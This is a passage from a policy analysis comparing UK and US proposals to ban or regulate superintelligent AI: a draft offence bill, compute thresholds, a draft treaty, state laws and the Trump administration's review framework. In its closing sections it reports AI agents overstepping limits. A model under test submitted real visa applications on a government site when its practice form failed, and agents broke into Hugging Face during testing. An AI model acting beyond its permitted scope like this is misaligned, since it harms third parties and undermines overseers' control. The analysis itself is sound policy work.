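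The word "can" is ambiguous, because a system in a sealed data centre can't do anything to the army until somebody connects it or it gets out. The drafters almost certainly meant the damage it could do if it were free, because elsewhere in the bill they tell courts to disregard precautions that merely manage a superintelligence's risks. Section 3 should make this explicit.

Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act on its own. A hacking tool that a hostile state could use to disable police communications might qualify, even if a person chose every target. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", so the definition may cover powerful cyberweapons that Sobel didn't have in mind.

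### Compute, skills and automated research

The draft treats compute as a precursor resource and would monitor it rather than limit it. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers of AI computing capacity, giving priority to those with a large national share. Designated suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer that it knew or suspected was using its compute for an offence. The draft sets no FLOP limit like the American pause's 10²⁵, so the size of a training run alone would never make it illegal.

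The draft also names four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it independently. The system still counts as acting independently if a person merely approves its plans without scrutiny, gives it access or carries out its instructions.

Some of these definitions cover ordinary business activities. A system has the money skill if it can obtain or direct enough assets, credit or revenue to buy services or hire people, with no minimum amount. A trading program that earned enough to rent a server could qualify, and so could an agent that runs an online shop. Dangerous technology means chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm. The skill includes procuring them as well as designing them, so on a broad reading, an agent that can buy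 a van by itself has it. The definition of manipulation is narrower. It covers persuading people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm and excludes speech and opinions protected by human rights law, so a chatbot that only changed people's political views wouldn't count.

The draft defines an accelerant as a research goal that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. It names one, automated AI research and development. This means AI does a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy", and the work could be choosing hypotheses, training models, generating training data or designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

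Automated research would therefore be legal if a person signed off each stage in advance. This is close to the rule that Casar's skinny bill would need, and much easier to apply than the American bill's phrase "greatly accelerate". But the section on automated research, unlike the section on skills, has no rule discounting perfunctory human involvement, so a manager might keep a whole research programme legal by approving plans without reading them.

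None of these categories would have effect until the Home Secretary specified them in regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to do so but sets no deadline, so a Home Secretary who disliked the law could delay for a long time before a court intervened. The ban on superintelligence itself needs no regulations and would start three months after the bill became law.

### The offences

A person commits the main offence, set out in section 7, by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of either. Facilitation includes automated AI research and anything designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to be better at autonomous hacking could therefore commit the offence even if superintelligence were decades away.

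Section 14 makes automated AI research a separate offence, which largely duplicates section 7. Section 9 bans deploying or operating a superintelligence intentionally, but not doing so recklessly, so a customer who ran one without realising what it was would probably not be guilty.

Under section 7(3), defendants charged with the intentional offence can't rely on the benefits they hoped for, a voluntary code, their own safety commitments or the fact that the work was a sideline to other research. A laboratory could not defend itself by showing that it had improved a model's hacking ability in order to protect hospitals, or that it had followed its own published safety policy in full.

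These exclusions don't apply to the reckless offence. Section 8 requires the prosecution to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The prosecution must also show that the defendant didn't properly consider the risk, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes the substantial risk, and the remaining question is whether the defendant behaved reasonably.

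The draft's standard is stricter than the usual one. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that people are reckless about damaging property only if they are aware of the risk, whereas the draft also covers a company that never thought about the risk. Skipping tests would therefore protect a company less than it might under the American bill.

When a court judges recklessness, it must consider the defendant's extra precautions, but not those meant "to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent," the development of superintelligence. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would help a defendant, but an excellent containment system wouldn't. The rule makes sense if ControlAI is right that nobody can control a superintelligence. Readers who think containment might work will find it perverse, because the court would disregard the measures most likely to help if prevention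 fails.

### The rules on precautions

Under section 13, the Home Secretary would require developers to filter training data, avoid rewarding behaviour that contributes to the four skills, and manage other abilities that might transfer to those skills. The last requirement could be the most expensive part of the bill, because programming ability transfers readily to hacking and is one of the main things that frontier developers sell.

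A developer that broke these rules without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence. If the breach was connected with the risk of superintelligence, it would also be enough to prove recklessness under section 7 unless there was evidence to the contrary. A technical failure, such as poor data filtering, could therefore help support a charge that carries a life sentence.

Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would also have to give Parliament evidence that they are adequate and restrict no more than the threat requires, then review that assessment at least every six months. This is one of the better ideas in the draft because it would give developers something concrete to challenge if the rules turned out to be useless or excessive.

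### Life sentences, fines and the destruction of models

Individuals convicted of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence could go to prison for life. The same maximum applies to automated AI research. The American maximum is 20 years.

A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act 2023. The £18 million maximum would apply to companies with a turnover below £180 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover it could be fined. A startup with a turnover of £6 million could be fined three years' revenue, while a company with a turnover of £30 billion could be fined £3 billion, or about five weeks' revenue. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about £4 million for the large company and £800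 for the startup.

Under the draft, the court must order the forfeiture of models, data, code, hardware and research records relevant to the offence, and then their destruction unless investigators need them. Unlike the American bill, the draft doesn't provide for dissolving companies. Most startups rent their chips, and because the draft makes no exception for innocent owners, a cloud provider could lose hardware because of a customer's crime.

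The forfeiture clause may also cover less than the drafters intended. It applies to things used in or produced by the development or operation "of an ASI system". If a company broke the law only by improving a model's hacking ability, the model might not be an ASI system, and the company's lawyers would argue that it is not subject to forfeiture.

Breaking the precaution rules is meant to carry a fine set by regulation, but an incorrect cross-reference in section 20 attaches the fine to a subsection about the Home Secretary's duty to review the rules. Courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake, as the House of Lords did in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but the judges in that case warned that criminal statutes may call for a stricter reading. Parliament could easily fix the error if the bill reached committee.

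### Who the ban spares

The most important exemption is for work done wholly outside the UK. An activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the country. The law would probably apply if researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters designed a training run for a data centre in Texas, but it wouldn't apply if the company moved the whole project to California.

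The draft bans operating a superintelligence, but it doesn't ban selling or operating a model with strong precursor skills, so British customers could still use one trained abroad. An American developer could train a better hacking model in the United States and sell it in London, while people at a British startup could go to prison for training the same model. The ban would give established American firms an advantage over British challengers for as long as it applied only in Britain.

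The draft would require the Home Secretary to try to secure a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The minister would also have to hold an international ministerial meeting every six months, report to Parliament every year and rehearse plans for a superintelligence appearing at home or abroad. The draft doesn't require the minister to succeed in securing a treaty, and the domestic ban would apply whether or not other countries agreed to one.

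Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence counts as having committed it too. Individuals, but not companies, have a defence if they can show that they didn't intend to take part in a forbidden activity, couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The defence would protect a payroll clerk, but an engineer who knew that the team was training a frontier model would struggle to meet the second condition.

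The bill would also protect some people who come forward. The Home Secretary would have to create a self-reporting scheme for accidents, open to those who could show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. People who informed on somebody else before they were under investigation could have their liability reduced, much as competition authorities treat the first member of a cartel to confess. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach would get immunity. But the Home Secretary would have six months to set up these schemes, while the offences would take effect after three, so for a time the safest course for a company that had made a mistake could be to keep quiet.

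The bans apply to the government too, because they bind the Crown, which includes the armed forces and intelligence services. The American bill, by contrast, may leave the Pentagon free to act. British legislation has to be explicit about this. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the smoking ban didn't apply in state prisons because the Act behind it did not bind the Crown. ControlAI's bill has a clause binding the Crown in the parts on offences and precursors, but not in the part on penalties and inspections. A secret Ministry of Defence project might therefore be illegal, yet inspectors would have no power to visit it.

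The bill also has no exemption for safety research, even inside government. Testers at the AI Security Institute might breach section 7 if they adapted a model to measure its maximum hacking ability.

The British bill also creates no licence like the American bill's charter, so no British official could permit anybody to build a superintelligence or to automate AI research. This removes one familiar route to regulatory capture, in which companies lobby officials for permits.

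The draft bill applies to everyone, with no exemption for small firms. Labour's 2024 manifesto, by contrast, promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) repeated that promise. The bill requires the burden of its precaution rules to be proportionate to the risk that a firm's work will improve a precursor skill. This should spare a company that makes spam filters, but it would give little relief to a startup trying to catch up with the frontier, because catching up largely means improving those skills.

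### Inspections and emergency orders

The Home Secretary would either enforce the law or delegate enforcement to a public authority, and the AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate. Inspectors could enter business premises without a court warrant, copy records and demand access to any AI system. They could also test the system without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the details of the test. This secrecy is sensible if a developer might otherwise train its next model to pass the test.

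The Home Secretary could order a company to stop work if the minister reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that the work risked contributing to superintelligence. This order, called a suspension notice, must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum and creates no right of appeal. A company could still ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was a good one.

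Section 29 would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction against a company that had done nothing wrong. The minister would need only a reasonable belief that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to deal with that risk. A direction can restrict a system's operator as well as its developer, so it could apply to a foreign model running in Britain. The minister must consider gentler measures first. Each direction lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. This time limit is stricter than the one for ordinary suspensions.

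### Sobel's separate shutdown power

Sobel had already proposed a narrower power for ministers in an amendment to another bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026.

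The minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had already been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order and practise using it. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

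A company forced to close for breaking these rules could also go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. These safeguards are better than any the superintelligence bill provides for its suspension notices.

The clause would require a minister to report every six months on a list of dangers, including AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It describes a class of systems "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", so superintelligence is an example of the class and not a name for it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates when it says the clause defines superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in law. The shutdown power does not depend on whether a system fits the description.

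The amendment covers AI made available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. That seems to leave out models that a developer is still testing, which the superintelligence bill largely covers. In July, Sobel cited a recent autonomous hack as a reason for the Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were being tested, so a similar incident in Britain might not have triggered the amendment's power.

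In the same article, Sobel acknowledged that a kill switch has limits and that superintelligence was the deeper problem. Months later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It listed a "Power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI safeguards, so ministers apparently still lacked a suitable power.

### What counts as a material improvement?

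Suppose that when the ban takes effect, one company, the leader, already sells a model that can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. A challenger's best model can manage only four-hour tasks. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports AI Security Institute tests in which the longest hacking jobs that leading models can dependably finish have doubled in length every five months since the end of 2024, so the challenger is only roughly five months behind. It then trains a new model that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks.

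The leader has not made an improvement if it only keeps selling its existing model. It finished training that model before the law existed, and the draft does not ban possessing or selling such a model. Whether the challenger has made an improvement depends on what a court compares its new model with.

The draft defines a material improvement only in section 13(2), and only for the rules on precautions. It means what a relevant expert would consider "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" in a skill. Sections 7 and 8, which can lead to a life sentence, refer to section 5, which lists the skills but not how to measure an improvement in them. A court would probably borrow the definition from section 13, although the draft limits that definition to "the purposes of this section".

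Even if the court did borrow it, the definition doesn't give a starting point for a new model. "The AI system's capacity" suggests comparing a system with its own earlier state. This works well when somebody downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to hack. It works badly when a company trains a model from scratch, since the untrained network can't hack at all. A court could also compare the new model with the developer's previous one, or with the best model that anyone has. The choice would matter a great deal:

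| What the court compares the model with | Leader keeps selling its eight-hour model | Leader trains a new eight-hour model | Challenger trains its first eight-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same network before training | No improvement | Improvement, from zero to eight hours | Improvement, from zero to eight hours |
| The developer's previous model | No improvement | No improvement | Improvement, from four to eight hours |
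| The best model anyone has | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The comparison with the untrained network probably fits the bill's wording best. It would stop both companies from training a new model of that quality, but the leader would still have an eight-hour model to sell and the challenger wouldn't. The comparison with the developer's previous model is harsher on the challenger, because the leader could also release cheaper or faster models with the same hacking skill. Only the comparison with the best model would let the challenger catch up, but it would also let any number of companies build hacking models as strong as the leader's, which is not what ControlAI wants. If foreign models counted, the British limit would rise whenever an American company released a better one.

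A material improvement doesn't by itself make the challenger guilty. If the challenger set out to match the hacking ability of the leader's model, perhaps to sell security tests, it would have acted intentionally, and section 7(3) would stop it from citing the benefits in its defence. If the model gained the skill as a by-product of learning to program, the prosecution would have to prove recklessness, though the presumption of substantial risk would help. The challenger could reply that a reasonable company would see little extra danger in a model no better than one already on sale. That is a decent argument, but few executives would want to rely on it when a conviction could bring a life sentence.

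The bill would also constrain the leader, which could not train a model with better hacking skill under any of the three comparisons. At the recent rate of progress, its product would soon be outdated compared with foreign ones. An emergency direction could also take its existing model out of use, because section 29 depends on the level of a skill, not on how much it has improved. The Home Secretary could in principle stop the eight-hour model and allow the four-hour one, but that decision would be temporary, so a challenger couldn't plan a business around it.

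The Home Secretary could make this slightly clearer by using the precaution rules to set thresholds that count as evidence of a material improvement. But the thresholds wouldn't be conclusive, and they would apply to section 13 rather than the main offence. Parliament would do better to write a fixed level of skill into section 7, for example by forbidding anyone to train a model that can reliably complete hacking tasks longer than a stated number of hours. An eight-hour limit would let the challenger lawfully catch up, while a four-hour limit would preserve the leader's advantage unless the law also made the leader withdraw the model it was already selling.

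## Other legal designs: compute limits, conditional permission and size thresholds

Both ban bills depend on judging what an AI system can do, often before anyone has finished training it. Other proposals use criteria that are easier to measure, such as the number of computing operations used to train a model, a company's revenue or a building's electricity supply, or they leave the judgment to an official. The choice affects which firms bear the burden, because a revenue threshold exempts most challengers and a halt on construction spares firms that have already built.

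### A bill that requires testing above 10²⁶ operations

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would cover any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. A training run of that size costs about $140 million at the chip speed and rental price used earlier.

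The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to Legisletter's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers above the threshold would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and the model's parameters. Testers would try to break the models' safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers, and would keep some tests classified. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. Publishing an open-weight model would count as releasing it.

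The bill doesn't set a pass mark, so a company could cooperate fully, do badly in every test and still release the model lawfully. Like the British bill's fines, the minimum fine is much harder on small firms. A startup with $6 million in revenue would owe all of it after six days, while a company with $30 billion in revenue would owe about 1.2% of it after a year.

S. 2938 defines superintelligence separately. According to Legisletter, the term covers AI that can run by itself for long periods in open-ended settings, is at least as good as people at most kinds of mental work, and may be able to rewrite itself to escape its overseers. A year later, Sanders and Casar's summary set the same standard of human-level performance, but the bill they then introduced set a higher one. The definition in S. 2938 determines what the department would study and does not prohibit anything. The department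 would then give Congress options, including nationalisation in extreme cases.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse in January.

### A draft treaty with much lower limits

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also ban post-training (the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) above 10²³ operations. Developers would have to report smaller runs in advance if the runs used more than 10²² operations.

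DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, shows how far apart the proposed thresholds are. It uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is more than three times the treaty's limit, a third of the threshold for the American pause and a thirtieth of the threshold in S. 2938.

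The treaty also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. This reinforces the limit on total operations, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, performing about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations but almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

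The proposal would keep current AI applications available, which amounts to a very strong form of grandfathering. A company that had already trained a model with 10²⁶ operations could go on selling it, while nobody could train a new one with more than a hundredth of that. The British bill would leave the leading firm exposed to better foreign products, but a treaty that most countries obeyed would remove that threat too. The leading firm's position would then be secure, though it couldn't improve its product much either.

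### Why better algorithms erode a compute limit

A compute threshold limits the ingredients that go into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, a result that takes C₀ operations today will take the following number after *t* months:

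C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

For a model that needed exactly 10²⁶ operations when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the formula gives these figures, with chip rental still at $2 an hour:

| Date | Operations needed for the same performance | Approximate chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| September 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| September 2029 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $2 million |
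| September 2032 | 7 × 10²² | $100,000 |

By the time a seven-year programme expired, someone could train an equivalent of the model it was set up to test while staying far below the threshold, and even under the treaty's cap.

The figure in the last row is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of between five and 14 months, and at 14 months the 2032 figure would be 1.6 × 10²⁴, more than 20 times higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most of the measured gains depend on scale, so small training runs have benefited much less than large ones. A fixed threshold therefore probably weakens more slowly than the table suggests. But even with a 14-month halving time, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by 90% in under four years.

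Developers can also get around a limit on training compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by using more compute to answer each question once training has ended. Chips also get cheaper, so more firms can afford to cross the threshold each year. A fixed threshold can therefore burden more companies while missing more of the dangerous models.

The obvious remedy is to lower the compute limit regularly. S. 2938 provides a slow way to do this. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The draft treaty would instead ban research into more efficient training, which weakens a fixed limit. Such a ban is probably the only way to make a fixed limit last, but governments would have to police what scientists work on and publish,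 even though research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

### Permission for developers who can show safety

In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different wording, under which developers could build stronger systems only after showing an independent authority that the systems were safe.

A ban that lets an official grant permission to applicants who meet a standard is a licensing scheme, even if nobody has yet qualified. The institute's statement of October 2025 also had conditions, but they concerned the state of science and public opinion, so meeting them would lift the ban for everyone at once. Under Aguirre's wording, each developer would presumably make a case for its own system, so one company could get permission while its rivals were still waiting.

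Aguirre's wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the authority would refuse permission if it couldn't tell whether a system was safe. S. 2938, by contrast, lets a company release its model even if testers find serious problems. As long as nobody knows how to demonstrate safety, Aguirre's licence would have the same effect as a ban on everyone. It would start to favour particular firms once the authority granted its first permission, most likely to a company with a large safety team, good lawyers and years of test results from earlier models.

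A law on these lines would also have to define the baseline a system must exceed to be covered, a problem it shares with the British bill's "material improvement". A fixed, published baseline at the frontier would let challengers catch up with the leader without seeking permission.

Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement because it is hard to prove that a system is safe without building it, and the same objection applies here. Under Aguirre's version, the authority could partly answer it by approving a system slightly stronger than the last one, studying it under tight controls and using the results to judge the next application. Medicines regulators similarly let a company try a drug on a few dozen people before it tries thousands. But this method depends on dangers appearing gradually and on containment being good enough during testing, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

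The American bill's federal charters are also licences, but the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so they could cover only less capable systems. Aguirre's wording includes no permanent ban, so an authority could in principle approve a superintelligence. People who think control is possible will consider that an advantage, but ControlAI presumably would not.

### The $500 million line in New York and California

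New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue threshold, but to be covered by its main duties a company must also have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, so a large group can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

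California partly exempts small frontier developers. One that passes 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to write, publish and follow a full safety framework.

Revenue is a good threshold for paperwork requirements because every company can look up its revenue, the threshold hardly burdens new entrants, and a firm that takes in half a billion dollars can afford the staff to comply. The two states' thresholds, if anything, slightly favour challengers.

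Revenue would be a poor threshold for a ban, because it is a weak guide to what a company is building. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without having a product. A revenue threshold would have exempted it, even though its goal is to build superintelligence. The threshold also uses the previous year's revenue, so a firm that is growing very fast can spend many months at the frontier before the rule applies to it.

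The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, which would have included a rich startup with no sales. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's by replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold and removing the prohibition. Both states' laws now require disclosure, but a company that discloses a danger may still release the model.

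### A halt on building data centres

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which would restrict AI data centres instead of models. It would stop their construction and upgrading across the country from the day it became law.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts, whatever its owner uses it for, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 20 megawatts supports roughly 14,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. The second test covers El Capitan, the government supercomputer that simulates nuclear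 weapons, because it uses liquid cooling and draws about 30 megawatts, and the bill has no exemption for government.

The halt would last until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, and AI companies would have to share their wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and affected communities would get a veto. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. That last requirement would make it clearer when the moratorium had ended than when the pause in S. 5493 had, since nobody would need to judge whether a department was fully staffed. It also makes the other conditions mostly political, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting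 any of them.

S. 4214 would not stop anyone from running an existing data centre, and it would not limit training. A company with 100,000 chips already installed could use them to train the most powerful model it could. The bill's findings cite the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but the bill would only slow the growth of the hardware that such a system might need.

The effect on competition would depend mainly on which buildings are already finished. Construction may neither "commence or proceed", so a half-built site would stand idle. The owners of finished sites, including the big cloud companies, would control a supply that could no longer grow, and could charge more for it. A challenger that had planned to build would have to rent, possibly from a competitor. Large firms could suffer too. Meta, for example, would have to stop work on any incomplete part of its huge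 Louisiana data centre, which the findings mention.

How long the advantage lasted would depend on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill leaves open. If replacing old chips with new ones counts, existing data centres would become outdated and their owners' advantage would fade over several years. If it doesn't, owners could multiply the computing power in their existing buildings, while newcomers would have no data centres in which to install new chips.

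The bill would also prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, making it harder for companies to avoid the restrictions by building abroad. No country has such laws now, so the rule would at first be close to a worldwide embargo. That would hurt American chipmakers and give foreign governments and firms a strong reason to buy or develop Chinese alternatives.

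### The Trump administration's "Super Intelligence" system

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The new name doesn't change the definitions in the two ban bills, but it makes official statements easy to misread. When the government addresses "SI companies", it means AI companies in general, whether or not they are building machines far beyond human ability.

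The same week, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary. Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

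An accident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported the accident itself, and the task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is now designing a process for reporting them.

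The detailed guidance that followed the demand is voluntary, although the demand sounds like law. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, recommends ten practices, including notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It sets no minimum revenue or compute, so it is aimed at small laboratories with strong agents as much as at OpenAI.

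A separate framework for reviewing new models was finished by the administration in August but not published. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though the government had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appeared to be excluded, but The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering including them. By early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through the reviews, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

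The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The best evidence is that OpenAI, at the administration's request, released a new model only to a small group of companies that the government approved, as Peers describes in *Trump’s Burdensome AI Regulation; Apple’s Price Hike*. A developer that complies with such a request is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It is worse off in one respect, because it has no decision to challenge, whereas a company refused a legal licence can usually see the criteria and appeal.

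Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the large firms because only they have read the rules. The argument is convincing but incomplete. A challenger that doesn't know what reviewers look for can't prepare, and may lose weeks that a better-informed rival would save. But the reviews also delay the leading closed models, while developers of open-weight models can apparently publish without waiting. The framework may therefore favour the incumbents over closed challengers but put them at a small disadvantage against open ones.

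The Trump administration agreed in September to release documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, but later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government also lacks the independent authority that Aguirre's wording would need. The natural candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A president who wants American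 companies to win the race would then have influence over the people who judge whether those companies' models are safe.

Clayton may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already work under such a body, but a federal regulator supervises it and has to approve its rules. Without similar supervision, the leading AI companies could set standards that suit their own methods and are expensive for newcomers to meet.

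### The designs compared

The table includes the two ban bills. Firms marked "spared" would be free from the design's main restriction, but some would still have smaller duties.

| Design | What triggers the rule | Who is covered | Who is spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban bill (S. 5493) | Superintelligence by either test, or any precursor trait; for the pause, 10²⁵ training operations | Any person or company | Developers of smaller systems without the traits; possibly federal agencies |
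| British ban bill | Ability to cause serious damage to national security; work that improves precursor skills; automated AI research | Anyone doing a substantial part of the work in the UK, including the government | Developers working wholly abroad; sellers of existing models, unless a minister intervenes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S. 2938) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Developers of such systems, open or closed | Everyone below the threshold; firms that take part in testing, whatever the results |
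| MIRI draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ training operations, or 10²³ in post-training; clusters larger than 16 H100 chips | Everyone in the member countries | Developers of small models; owners of small clusters; firms with existing models |
| Aguirre's wording | Building a stronger system | Any developer | Developers that convince the authority |
| New York and California laws | Frontier development and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Challengers with low revenue, however well funded |
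| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | Anyone who builds or expands one | Owners of finished data centres |
| Federal "Super Intelligence" system | For reviews, a closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks; for reports, an incident | In practice, the leading closed developers for reviews and all AI companies for incident reports | Apparently open-weight developers, for reviews; in law, any company that declines to take part |

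## Whether existing AI systems already meet the definitions

Some models on sale probably already have abilities that both ban bills restrict. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, which can take over a fairly secure computer network without human help. It is harder to say whether it also counts as a superintelligence, because the definitions depend on things nobody has measured, and the researchers who ran the best tests weren't trying to settle a legal question.

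### Hacking

The best evidence on hacking comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's earlier simulations included a weak route for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time.

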